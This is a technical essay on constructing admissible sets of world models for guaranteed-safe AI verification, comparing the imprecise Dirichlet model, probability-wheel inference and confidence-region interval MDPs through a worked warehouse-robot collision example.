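# Constructing the set of admissible world models from data and expert judgment

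## What a set of models is for and when a guarantee over it holds

A world model is a mathematical description of the possible outcomes of an AI system's actions and their probabilities. Engineers need such a model to prove that a system is safe, because a proof can cover only a world that has been described mathematically. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) combines the world model with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. In the simplest case, the specification is a safety limit, which is a maximum probability of some harm.

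A guarantee holds relative to a world model, and the main difficulty is that nobody knows which model is true. Even a flawless proof guarantees nothing about the real world if its model is false. One response is to gather all the models that the evidence does not rule out, called the admissible set, and require a proof that holds in each of them. If the true model is in the set, a condition known as containment, the proof applies to the real world even though nobody can say which model is the true one.

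The usefulness of the guarantee then depends on which models the builder includes. A very wide set includes worlds in which no useful system could meet the limit, so the verifier can't prove that any useful system meets it across the whole set. Verification is easier with a narrow set, but the set may leave out the true model.

### One collision in 200 moves

For example, a warehouse robot might have completed 190 of 200 logged moves, stalled harmlessly in 9 and hit something in 1. The simplest world model of a single move has three probabilities that sum to one. Estimated from the log, they are 95% for completion, 4.5% for a stall and 0.5% for a collision. If the safety limit allows collisions in at most 1% of moves, the robot passes comfortably on these estimates.

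But a worse robot could easily have produced the same log. If moves are independent, a robot that collides in 1% of its moves will have at most one collision in 200 moves about 40% of the time, and one that collides in 2% of its moves will do so about 9% of the time. More data shrink the error in a plain average, but the probability that the average overstates true performance tends to one half (Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*). With rare events, that probability can be higher. If the robot's true collision rate were 0.6%, about two in three logs of 200 moves would put it at 0.5% or zero.

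A set of distributions can replace the single estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator admits every distribution with a collision probability between 0.1% and 3% and a stall probability between 2% and 9%. This is a credal set, an admissible set whose members are probability distributions. Credal sets are usually closed and convex, so they include their boundary and every mixture of their members. Including the mixtures doesn't make a limit on the collision probability of a single move harder to meet, because a mixture of two distributions never makes a collision more likely than the worse of the two.

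The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any model in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. For a collision they are 0.1% and 3%. For completion they are 88% and 97.9%, because the probabilities of completion and the other two outcomes must sum to 100%. Verifying a collision limit requires only the upper probability of a collision, and at 3% the robot fails the check. The robot may still meet the limit, but the operator has to log more moves or find another source of knowledge before anyone can prove it. If the operator had admitted every possible distribution, the upper probability would have been 100%, a bound that rules out nothing.

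### What the proposals ask of a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system permits a single world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. The model must cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. Over-approximation means including more possibilities than reality contains, so that the model errs on the side of caution.

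The paper's appendix formally defines a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation, so the set is now inside the model. An ordinary model with exact probabilities is the special case where the set has one member, and the appendix lists credal sets as another case. When a model returns a set at every step, the robot's collision rate can vary within its range from move to move, as it might when a floor gets wet and dries again, whereas a set of whole models assumes one unknown rate for all moves.

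People are the hardest part of a warehouse to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, so they propose using nondeterminism instead. The modeller lists each person's possible behaviours without saying how likely each one is, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them. For example, a worker beside the robot's path may wait or may step in front of it, and the proof has to hold in both cases. Here too, a larger set makes the specification harder to satisfy, and if the list includes a worker diving under the wheels, no robot could pass.

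Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex for any adequate model. A model can include its own uncertainty, any AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible, and every other safety strategy also rests on assumptions about the world. The second answer is weaker than it looks, because a model inside a capable AI system helps a verifier only if people can extract and audit it. The first matters most to a builder, but someone still has to quantify the uncertainty. The paper's illustration assumes this has been done. If the model is wrong with at most some fixed probability per step, the chance that a proven policy keeps to its specification is at least the chance that the model is right at every step. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, that lower bound is about 82% over 200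 steps.

The authors suggest several ways to obtain the models. Engineers can write them by hand, language models can draft them as probabilistic programs, or, most ambitiously, someone can prove that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Bayesian inference over theories comes closest to a method for constructing a set, since it gives each theory a weight, but the authors do not say how low a weight must be to exclude a theory. They also give no rule for turning 200 logged moves, or an engineer's opinion, into a set with a stated probability of not containing the true model.

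The British research funder ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, built a programme on these ideas. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), defined correctness over a class of models as requiring that the probability of harmful outcomes in every model stay within a risk criterion that society sets. It described credal sets as an elegant baseline for combining probability with nondeterminism. ARIA asked applicants for a language for writing such models down and left later users to supply the contents.

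By November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the programme's track for training specialised AI systems and broadened the programme's mathematical toolkit beyond the control of physical systems. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that general-purpose systems had improved faster than he expected and that training specialised ones no longer seemed worth the money. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, Ammann writes that the programme also changed direction because international consensus on verified gatekeepers for powerful AI had become less likely.

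Despite all this, Ammann still wants a framework that supports both Bayesian uncertainty, which puts a probability on every possibility, and Knightian uncertainty, which leaves some possibilities without one. She still aims to move from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models and envisages specifications that cap the probability of harm, for instance by comparison with doing nothing. She also plans tools to elicit assumptions from people whose knowledge is tacit or partial. She argues that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. An admissible set is one of those assumptions, and Ammann describes no method for building it. A builder can learn from her thesis and from Dalrymple and colleagues what kind of object to deliver, but very little about how to derive it from evidence.

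### Adding the risk that the set misses the truth

Suppose a builder has a set and the verifier has done its work. Two risks remain, and a short calculation joins them. Let ε be the verifier's bound, the largest probability of harm in any member of the set. Let δ be the error rate, the largest allowed probability that the construction misses the true model. If the true model is in the set, harm has probability at most ε. If it is outside, the proof is silent and harm could be certain. Therefore

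P(harm) ≤ (1 − δ)·ε + δ·1 = ε + δ − εδ ≤ ε + δ.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derived the same expression for safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is adequately safe for a given use. Their expert believes, with confidence 1 − x, that a system fails on less than a fraction y of demands. The least favourable belief consistent with that statement assigns probability 1 − x to a failure rate of exactly y and probability x to a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most x + y − xy.

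If ε is one in a million and δ is 5%, their sum is 5.0001%. Improving the verified bound ε to one in a billion changes only the fifth digit, whereas halving the error rate δ nearly halves the total. Choosing δ therefore needs as much care as the proof. Bloomfield and colleagues call such reasoning unforgiving. An expert who needs a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, and has an argument for 1 in 10,000, must be 99.91% confident in that argument. For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, the confidence must exceed 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever claim that much confidence or that others would believe them.

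Their small experiment suggests how far actual confidence falls short. Twelve assessors judged the failure probability of a safety function over four rounds of presentation, questions and discussion. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it failed on fewer than 1 demand in 100. With those numbers, the inequality gives a bound of 10.9%, but the failure probability that Bloomfield and colleagues drew from the group's judgements was about 1%. Most of the gap arises because the inequality treats everything outside the claim as certain failure.

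If a builder can defend the milder assumption that harm outside the set is never more than 100 times ε, the total in the example drops from 5% to about six in a million. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a factor of 100 as a possible assumption but warn that it is harder to defend. In effect, the assumption requires a second, larger set around the first, which also needs evidence.

Reducing δ by testing requires many tests. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) calculate in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that a system must survive 4,602 demands without a failure before its testers can claim, with 99% confidence, that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. This figure assumes that the testers recognise every failure and that the tests mirror real use. Doubt about either assumption adds to the remaining 1%, and running more of the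 same tests does not remove this added doubt.

Sometimes the practical solution is to make a weaker claim. In the early 1990s, nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for the Sizewell B reactor's protection software. A review of the wider plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger reliability claim.

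### Coverage, posterior probability and coherence

The inequality does not define what δ is the probability of. That depends on how the builder obtained the set, and it determines what an auditor can honestly write in a certificate.

Coverage is a property of the procedure that builds the set. A procedure has coverage of at least 1 − δ if, were the operator to collect the 200-move log repeatedly from the same robot and compute a new set each time, at least that share of the sets would contain the true model. Simeone proves that the worst-case performance over such a set is then a valid guarantee with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds even when the operator uses the same data to choose the system's action, because a set that contains the true model gives a valid bound for every action at once. The auditor may therefore write that the limit holds throughout a set built by a procedure that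 misses the true model in at most a fraction δ of repeated logs.

The error rate δ limits how often a log leads to a false certificate, but it does not directly limit the share of issued certificates that are false. Suppose a manufacturer submits 1,000 robots, all of which break the limit. With δ at 5%, about 50 of them could still pass, and all of their certificates would be false.

A posterior probability is conditional on the log the operator actually has. The builder starts with a prior, a distribution over models that expresses what seemed plausible before the data, and updates it on the log by Bayes' rule. The builder then keeps a set of models that together hold at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability. The auditor may then write that, given this prior and this log, the true model is in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the limit holds in every model in the set.

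The two kinds of δ can be nearly equal. A uniform prior gives the 4,602 demands of Bishop and colleagues, and the repeated-sampling calculation gives 4,603. For the robot's log, the result depends more on the prior, because one collision is too little evidence to outweigh that choice. A uniform prior on the collision rate p gives a probability of about 9% that the rate exceeds 2%. A prior proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which favours rates near zero and near one, gives less than 2%. Simeone adds that the choice of model family also biases everything computed from it, and no prior within the family can correct for that.

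When there is no log and experts state the bounds, an auditor can check only whether the bounds are coherent, meaning that at least one distribution satisfies them all. Suppose an engineer says that the robot completes at most 90% of its moves, stalls in at most 5% and collides in at most 1%. The ceilings add up to 96%, so no distribution over these three outcomes satisfies them and the engineer has to revise. Raising the first ceiling to 98% makes the bounds coherent, and a verifier can then use them. But this check doesn't test the bounds against the robot's behavior, so coherent bounds can still be wrong. The auditor can claim only that anyone who accepts the stated bounds must also accept that harm has probability at most ε. If the experts put a number on their own doubt, the inequality applies again, but the total is a statement of belief. An auditor who adds 5% from repeated logs to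 5% from an expert's doubt has to explain what the resulting 10% means.

Before opening the robot's log, the builder fixes the target and the structure. The target could be the collision probability of a single move or a whole table of probabilities for each state and action. The structure includes assumptions such as whether wet and dry floors share the same probabilities. The builder then chooses a construction method that suits the evidence, since counts, a simulator's predictions and the opinions of two engineers call for different methods. If there are several sources, the builder must also combine them and decide how to handle disagreements. It makes sense to set the width of the set only after these choices, weighing the risk of excluding the true model against the risk of making the set too wide to prove anything. The builder must then check the finished set against data not used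 to construct it, first in tests and later through monitoring while the robot is at work.

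## Building the set from counts with the imprecise Dirichlet model

The robot's log reduces to three counts: 190 completions, 9 stalls and 1 collision. The standard Bayesian way to turn counts into probabilities usually starts with a Dirichlet prior over p_1 to p_K, the unknown probabilities of the K possible outcomes. This prior has two settings. The prior mean t_j is the probability one expects for outcome j before seeing data, and the strength s is the number of observations the prior is worth. The prior density is proportional to the product of the terms p_j^(s·t_j − 1).

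If outcome j occurs n_j times in a log of N observations, the probability of that log is the product of the terms p_j^n_j. Bayes' rule multiplies the two products, which adds the exponents. The posterior is therefore another Dirichlet distribution, with strength N + s, and its mean for outcome j is the probability that the next observation will be j:

P(next outcome is j) = (n_j + s·t_j) / (N + s).

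This is an average of the observed frequency and the prior mean, weighted by N and s. A builder with no prior knowledge still has to choose s and every t_j. A common choice is the uniform prior, which sets s to K and each t_j to 1/K, adding one imaginary observation to every category.

Under the uniform prior, whether the robot meets a 1% limit on collision probability depends on how the operator categorizes the outcomes. With three outcomes, the collision probability is 2/203, or 0.99%, just inside the limit. If the operator had sorted the same collisions by whether the robot hit a shelf, a pallet, a wall, another robot or a person, the log would have seven categories, five of them collisions, and the collision probability would be 6/207, or 2.9%. If the operator had instead sorted the completed moves into 20 categories, one per aisle, it would be 2/222, or 0.90%.

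*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) compares the standard priors for "no information" and finds that all but one depend on the categories in this way. With the uniform prior, splitting the categories finely enough can move the estimated probability anywhere between 0 and 1. The exception is Haldane's prior, the limit as s goes to zero, which returns the observed frequency. But if a log contains no collisions, Haldane's prior assigns collisions zero probability, so it is useless for checking a safety limit.

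### Walley's set of priors

*Inferences from Multinomial Data* (Walley, 1996) poses the problem with a bag of marbles whose contents are unknown, so nobody can list the colours before the first draw. Walley proposed an invariance principle, which says that the conclusions should not depend on the categories used to describe the data and the event of interest. His imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM) satisfies this principle by fixing only the strength s and admitting every combination of positive prior means that sum to one. The user updates each prior on the counts and reports the range of the results.

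The range follows directly from the formula above. The lower probability of outcome j comes from letting t_j approach 0, and the upper probability from letting it approach 1:

lower = n_j / (N + s),  upper = (n_j + s) / (N + s),  width = s / (N + s).

One can read s as a number of extra observations with unknown outcomes. The lower bound is the frequency of j if none of them was j, and the upper bound is its frequency if all of them were. Before any data, every outcome has the vacuous bounds 0 and 1. After s actual observations, the distance between the bounds has halved, and with more data both approach the observed frequency.

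The bounds do not depend on the number of categories K. Merging categories of a Dirichlet distribution sums their counts and their shares of the prior strength, while the total strength stays at s. The set already contains every way of dividing s among the categories, so splitting collisions into five kinds does not change the bounds on the overall probability of a collision.

In Walley's example, one of six draws from a bag of marbles was red. The probability of red on the next draw is then between 0.125 and 0.375 at s = 2, and between 0.143 and 0.286 at s = 1. Lee's *Imprecise Dirichlet Model* recomputes these bounds and also gives the probabilities under a uniform prior, which are 0.20 with four colours, 0.25 with two categories (red and not red), and 0.33 with three categories of which two count as red. All three lie within the bounds for s = 2.

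For the robot at s = 2, the denominator is 202. The probability of a collision lies between 1/202 and 3/202, or 0.50% and 1.49%. The probability of a stall lies between 4.46% and 5.45%, and that of completion between 94.06% and 95.05%. With the endpoints included, the possible distributions form a triangle, and each corner assigns both extra observations to a single outcome. This triangle is a closed, convex credal set, which a verifier can use by checking its three corners. Each outcome's interval is just under one percentage point wide. That width hardly matters for completion, but it makes the upper bound on the collision probability three times the lower bound.

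At s = 1 the collision bounds are 0.50% and 0.995%, so the robot meets a 1% limit. At s = 2 it fails, and the operator would need 98 more moves without a collision to meet the limit.

The invariance principle covers the list of outcomes but not the list of conditions. Suppose the builder wants separate probabilities for wet and dry floors, and 20 of the 200 moves, none of them a collision, were on wet floors. Each condition has its own N. At s = 2, the upper probability of a collision is 2/22, or 9.1%, on wet floors and 3/182, or 1.6%, on dry ones. In a Markov decision process (MDP), where the builder needs a set for every state and action, any pair that does not appear in the log keeps the vacuous bounds of 0 and 1. Even with the IDM, the builder therefore still has to decide how finely to divide the conditions.

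### The bounds concern the next move

Each number in the interval from 0.50% to 1.49% is a posterior mean, an average over all the collision rates that remain possible for the robot under one prior. The interval shows how much this average changes from prior to prior. It is not a range that probably contains the true rate, which is much less certain. For the marbles at s = 2, Lee gives predictive bounds of 0.125 and 0.375, but a 95% credible interval of 0.003 to 0.659 for the proportion of red.

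The bounds therefore carry no coverage guarantee. Suppose a robot's true collision rate is 2% per move. If its log of 200 moves contains two collisions or fewer, the upper bound at s = 2 is at most 4/202, or 1.98%, which is below the true rate. Nearly a quarter of all such logs have this problem, and at s = 1 about 43% do. The upper bound averaged over repeated logs is (N·p + s)/(N + s), which is above the true rate p, but a builder has only one log. The error rate δ can't be determined from s, and intervals with a stated coverage need a different construction.

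An auditor can certify that everyone who accepts the log, and whose prior belongs to Walley's set, must give a collision on the next move a probability of at most 1.49%. If that move were a collision, the upper probability for the one after it would rise from 3/202 to 4/203. The upper probability of two collisions in a row is therefore about a third higher than the square of 1.49%, and a verifier who treats the upper bound as a fixed rate will understate the risk of repeated collisions.

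### Choosing the strength

The choice of s can determine whether the robot passes, so it needs a justification. As s goes to zero, the set shrinks to Haldane's prior, which is overconfident. As s grows without limit, the set can approximate every possible prior, and no amount of data narrows the bounds. The sets for different values of s are nested, so a larger s always gives more cautious bounds. Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2.

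The main argument for setting s to at least 1 is that the IDM then includes the answers of rival schools of statistics. Bernard takes an example with eight successes in ten trials and asks whether the chance of success exceeds one half. The classical test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable if the chance were one half. But this value depends on when the experimenter had planned to stop and on whether the observed result itself counts as extreme. In the example it ranges from 11/1024 to 56/1024, or 1.1% to 5.5%, which includes the usual 5% threshold. Under the standard Bayesian priors, the posterior probability that the chance is at most one half falls within the same range, whose ends are exactly the IDM's lower and upper posterior probabilities at s = 1.

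The same agreement holds for the robot's log. At s = 1, the posterior probability that its collision rate exceeds 2% lies between 1.8% and 8.9%. The upper bound equals the probability that a robot with a rate of exactly 2% has at most one collision in 200 moves. So the full set of posteriors contains the repeated-sampling answer, even though the bounds on the probability of a collision on the next move don't.

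Bernard's argument for s = 2 relies on problems with many categories, such as estimating an average from measurements that can take hundreds of values. A prior that places a strength of 1 on the smallest value, 1 on the largest, and almost nothing between them amounts to a uniform prior on the average. Its total strength is 2, so a smaller s would exclude a prior that many statisticians find reasonable. The ordinary uniform prior also has a strength of 2 when there are two categories, but its strength is 3 when there are three, so even s = 2 excludes it in that case. Bernard considers the choice of s unsettled and lists finding a principle that would cap it as an open problem.

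The builder must fix the value of s before opening the log, because anyone who chose it afterwards could pick one that lets the robot pass. For a rare and serious harm, s = 2 seems the better choice, because it requires a modest number of extra moves.

The choice of prior can still matter after many trials. Bernard gives the example of an event that never occurs in 100 trials. At s = 1, the posterior probability that the event's rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 ranges from 0 to 90.5%, depending on the prior. This wide range reflects how little information 100 trials provide about such a low rate, whereas any single prior would give one precise probability.

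### Objections and the probability wheel

The journal printed Walley's paper with a discussion, and Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, list the main complaints, some of which Walley shared. After a single observation, the lower probability that the second will match it is 1/(1 + s). If a robot has completed one move, the model therefore gives it at least a 50% chance of completing the next at s = 1, and at least 33% at s = 2. Several discussants thought these lower probabilities were too high for a method that starts from ignorance.

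The other complaints are about information the IDM doesn't use. Its bounds depend only on the outcome's count and the total count. At s = 2, the upper probability that the next move has an outcome not seen before is 0.99% after 200 moves, whether those moves produced 3 kinds of outcome or 30. But if a robot keeps failing in new ways, it will probably fail in others too. The IDM also gives the same bounds for a specific new outcome, such as a dropped load, as for the event that any new outcome occurs.

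Coolen and Augustin's alternative, nonparametric predictive inference, uses no prior and has no strength parameter to choose. They model the process as an arrow spun on a wheel, where each category occupies a single segment of unknown size. The N observations are lines that divide the wheel into N slices, and the next observation is equally likely to fall in any slice. Lines of the same category must lie next to each other. A slice between two such lines must belong to that category, while a slice between lines of different categories could belong to either of them or to a new one.

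Walley's bag example has three blue marbles, two green and one red, so the wheel has six slices. The single red line touches two slices, and the red segment might fill both or be hardly wider than the line, so the probability of red lies between 0 and 2/6. When at least two categories have been observed, the bounds for a single observed category are (n_j − 1)/N and (n_j + 1)/N. The lower bound becomes positive only once the category has been observed twice, which answers the complaint about boldness. For the robot's collisions, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 2/200, which is exactly 1%.

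| Method | Red marble (1 in 6) | Collision (1 in 200) | One named new outcome | Any new outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, s = 1 | 14.3–28.6% | 0.50–0.995% | 0–0.50% | 0–0.50% |
| IDM, s = 2 | 12.5–37.5% | 0.50–1.49% | 0–0.99% | 0–0.99% |
| Probability wheel | 0–33.3% | 0–1.00% | 0–0.50% | 0–1.50% |

The last two columns are for the robot after 200 moves with three kinds of outcome. With 30 kinds, the wheel's upper probability for any new outcome would rise from 1.5% to 15%, while the IDM's would stay the same. If the builder is sure that the list of outcomes is complete, new outcomes can be ruled out. Coolen and Augustin later derived the bounds for a known number of categories in *A nonparametric predictive alternative to the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*.

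The wheel does not satisfy Walley's invariance principle. Suppose four draws produce one red, one yellow, one blue and one white marble. The probability that the fifth is red or yellow lies between 0 and 1. If the same draws had been recorded as two "red or yellow" and two "other", it would lie between 1/4 and 3/4. Coolen and Augustin defend this by arguing that a finer description needs more data to support it. Their argument is statistically reasonable but awkward for certification, because a manufacturer could narrow the bounds by keeping a coarser log. An auditor using the wheel would have to fix the categories in advance, just as one using the IDM has to fix s.

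The method assumes that each category forms one segment of the wheel, although *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) describes it as making no prior assumptions about the data. Coolen and Augustin acknowledge that without the segment assumption every bound would be vacuous. They also grant that the IDM has practical advantages, since it can answer questions beyond predictions of future observations and can incorporate prior knowledge.

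### When the log may be wrong

Both methods assume that every entry in the log is correct. A real collision log contains mistakes, such as a light scrape recorded as a completed move or a sensor fault recorded as a collision. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) proved in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* that if every outcome has a positive probability, however small, of being recorded as each of the others, the IDM's bounds remain 0 and 1 after any amount of data.

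A case with two outcomes shows why. Suppose each move is either a collision or clear, and each entry in the log is wrong with probability ε. The log shows two moves, both entered as clear. Let u be the prior mean for a clear move and let s be 2. Three histories could lie behind this log, and each has a weight, which is its prior probability multiplied by the probability that it would produce these entries. Leaving out a common factor, the weights are:

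- both moves were clear: (1 − ε)² · 2u(1 + 2u)
- one was clear and one a collision: 2ε(1 − ε) · 2u · 2(1 − u)
- both were collisions, entered wrongly: ε² · 2(1 − u)(3 − 2u)

Computing the IDM's upper probability of a collision requires letting u approach 0. The first two weights then vanish because they contain the factor u, but the third approaches 6ε², which is positive. All the belief moves to the history with two wrong entries, and the predicted probability of a collision goes to 100%. If ε = 0, only the first history is possible, so the factor u cancels and the probability of a collision can't exceed 50%.

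Someone who is almost certain that every move is a collision will conclude that an entry to the contrary is wrong. The IDM's set contains priors arbitrarily close to that certainty, so for any finite log some of them barely change. With ε at 1%, a prior mean of 99.9% for collisions gives a prediction of 62% after the two clear entries, and a prior mean of 99.9999% gives 99.8%.

Piatti and colleagues also give an example with 12 entries of one kind, 23 of the other and an error rate of 20%. As the prior mean for the first kind rises, the predicted probability of that kind appears to settle at about 0.34, and it climbs to 1 only when the prior mean is between 0.99999 and 1. The bounds remain vacuous when the error rate is unknown, if the error rate varies from entry to entry or follows any continuous distribution.

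Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, showed that the problem extends beyond Dirichlet priors. Walley had already shown that learning is impossible from complete ignorance, where every question about the unknown probabilities has a vacuous answer. Learning is possible under the IDM because it assumes only near-ignorance, which is vacuous about the probability of each outcome but not about every other quantity. For example, with two outcomes, the product of their probabilities could be as high as 1/4, but at s = 2 its expected value is at most 1/6 under every prior in the set.

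Learning is possible under near-ignorance only if the data can rule out the extreme priors. If the records are perfect, a log that contains even one clear move has zero likelihood for a robot that always collides. If the records can contain errors, every log has a positive likelihood under every collision rate. Piatti and colleagues prove that when the likelihood is continuous and positive everywhere, any quantity with a vacuous prior expectation also has a vacuous posterior expectation.

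For the IDM with a finite list of possible entries, the upper probability of an outcome falls below 1 if and only if the log contains at least one entry that this outcome could never have produced. The lower probability rises above 0 if and only if the log contains at least one entry that only this outcome can produce.

For a collision limit, missed collisions and false alarms therefore have very different effects. Suppose the robot sometimes reports a collision that did not happen but never misses a real one. Every "completed" entry then proves that the robot moved without a collision. The single reported collision may not be real, so the lower probability drops to 0, but the upper probability at s = 2 is still no more than 1.49%. If instead a collision can be recorded as a completed move or as a stall, even once in a million times, the upper probability is 100%, and even a million clean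 entries would not reduce it.

Applying the IDM to the entries themselves and correcting for errors afterwards can give impossible probabilities. Piatti and colleagues tried this on ten entries, none of them of the first kind, with an error rate of 20%. The corrected upper probability of the first outcome was −5%. The correction fails because a 20% error rate implies that at least 20% of entries will be of the first kind in the long run, whereas the standard IDM allows any share from 0 to 100%. Restricting the priors to the possible shares again makes the bounds as wide as they can be.

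Most users of the IDM ignore recording errors, and Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that doing so has produced useful results in several applications. They call the conflict between the theory and this practical success an open problem.

### Keeping the prior means away from 0 and 1

They suggest fixing this by admitting only priors at least some fixed distance from the extremes. Their preliminary experiments indicated that learning then resumes, however small the distance. For the robot's log, we can group completions and stalls together as clear moves, set s to 2, and assume that the log misses 1% of collisions and contains no false alarms. If the builder then caps the prior mean for a collision at 99.9999%, the upper probability of a collision falls from 100% to about 1.5%, almost the same as with perfect records. If the log missed half of all collisions, the upper probability would be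 about 3%.

A cap so close to 1 works because there are 199 clear entries. For all of them to be missed collisions, 199 errors must have occurred, each with a probability of 1%, and only a prior mean within about 10^−390 of 1 could outweigh that evidence. With two entries, the choice of cap matters a great deal, as the predictions of 62% and 99.8% showed. A builder can therefore test the repair by trying several caps and checking that the upper probability hardly changes.

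With the repair, the model can no longer claim ignorance, because it rules out some collision probabilities before seeing any data, and the log can't be used to decide where the cap should be. The repair also breaks the invariance principle. If every category must have a prior mean of at least one in a million, then five kinds of collision together have at least five in a million, so the answer again depends on the list of categories, though only slightly when the minimum is tiny. Piatti and colleagues think the main weakness of the approach is that no particular distance can be justified. For a warehouse robot the justification may be easy, since no engineer believes that it collides on 99.9999% of its moves, and experts can often defend much tighter limits on the prior means.

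The chance m that the log misses a collision is harder to establish, and the upper probability grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − m). The operator cannot estimate m from the 200 moves, because a missed collision looks the same in the log as a clear move. The operator needs a separate test, such as staging collisions of varying force and counting how many the log records.

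## Building the set from confidence regions with a stated error rate

A confidence region has a stated coverage, which the IDM lacks. The builder chooses the error rate δ, and a statistical inequality gives the width needed to achieve it. The set then has coverage of at least 1 − δ whatever the true probabilities are, provided the log is accurate and each move is an independent draw from fixed probabilities.

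### From transition counts to a worst case

Verifiers usually need a set for a whole MDP, where each action in each state can lead to several next states. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard construction. The builder counts how often the agent took each action in each state and how often each next state followed, then puts a confidence interval around the observed frequency of each transition (a combination of state, action and next state). The result is an interval MDP, which admits every model whose transition probabilities all lie in their intervals. If the log has no record of an action in a given state, the probabilities of its transitions keep the vacuous bounds of 0 and 1, as with the IDM.

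The guarantee requires every interval to contain its true value. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities. The builder can therefore divide δ equally among the transitions, and the true MDP will lie in the set with probability at least 1 − δ.

Next, the verifier looks for the worst model in the set by robust value iteration. Let V(s) be the probability of reaching a goal from state s that the agent can guarantee. It is 1 at the goal, and elsewhere it satisfies

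V(s) = max over actions a of [ min over μ in P(s,a) of Σ μ(s′)·V(s′) ],

where P(s,a) is the set of admissible distributions over the next state s′. The verifier starts with V = 0 everywhere except the goal and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle. To check a fixed policy, it uses the policy's action in place of the maximum.

For intervals, the minimum is easy to compute. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that assigns each next state its lower bound, then gives the remaining probability to the worst state until it reaches its upper bound, then to the next worst, and so on. Suppose the warehouse robot retries after every stall, and the intervals allow at most 3.4% collisions, at most 9.3% stalls and at least 90.0% completions. Collisions get their full 3.4%, completions stay at 90.0%, and stalls get the remaining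 6.6%. The probability that the robot collides before it completes the move is then 3.4/(3.4 + 90.0), or 3.6%, compared with 0.5% under the observed frequencies.

Researchers call guarantees of this kind probably approximately correct (PAC), a term that Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, traces to Leslie Valiant's work on classification. A PAC method gives an answer within a chosen distance of the right one ("approximately") with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"). For an interval MDP, the verifier can bound the distance by computing the best and worst cases, since the true value lies between them whenever the true model is in the set.

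### Three bounds on the collision rate

The builder can choose from several inequalities. They give very different upper bounds at δ = 5% for the robot's log of 200 moves with one collision.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an observed frequency f differs from the true probability p by t or more:

P(|f − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nt²).

Setting the right side equal to δ gives a half-width of √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), which is 0.096 for 200 moves. Adding this to the observed 0.5% gives an upper bound of 10.1%.

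The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of collisions. Its upper end is the collision rate at which the probability of logging at most one collision is 2.5%. For the robot, this rate is about 2.8%.

Weissman's inequality covers the whole distribution over outcomes. It bounds the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities. With K outcomes, the probability that this distance is r or more is at most (2^K − 2)·exp(−Nr²/2). *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) applies the version for three outcomes, where the factor in front is 6. For the robot, the radius r is about 0.22. Any probability added to collisions must come from completions or stalls and therefore counts twice in the distance, so the collision rate can rise by only half the radius, which gives an upper bound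 of 11.4%.

Hoeffding's bound is wide because its half-width ignores the observed frequency. It has to be valid even for an event with a probability of one half, whose frequency over 200 moves has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 0.5%, the standard deviation is only 0.5 points. The Clopper–Pearson interval accounts for this difference. If the robot had no further collisions, the Clopper–Pearson bound would fall to 1% after a total of 555 moves, whereas Hoeffding's bound would take about 18,600. Nevertheless, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) report in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that existing tools for verifying MDPs from samples usually rely on Hoeffding's inequality. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) had already called the statistical methods in the leading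 algorithms "quite naive" in *What Are the Odds?*.

Weissman's bound is wider still because it covers completions and stalls as well as collisions. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) proves it by applying Hoeffding's inequality to groups of outcomes and adding up the error probabilities, which widens the bound. Three outcomes form six groups, excluding the empty group and the group of all three, which explains the factor of 6. With three outcomes, the L1 ball is exactly the set that the builder would get from three Hoeffding intervals at δ/3 each.

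With more outcomes, the two sets differ. For ten outcomes and 200 moves, the ball lets a single outcome rise by up to 15.8 points, compared with 12.2 for the divided Hoeffding intervals. But the ball also limits the combined rise of any group of outcomes to 15.8 points, while the intervals let several outcomes rise by up to 12.2 points each. The ball can therefore give a tighter bound on the total probability of harm when several outcomes are harmful.

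If the specification concerns only collisions, the builder can also allocate all of δ to the upper end of one interval. The Clopper–Pearson bound then falls from 2.8% to 2.35%. This is still higher than the IDM's 1.49% at s = 2, which has no coverage guarantee.

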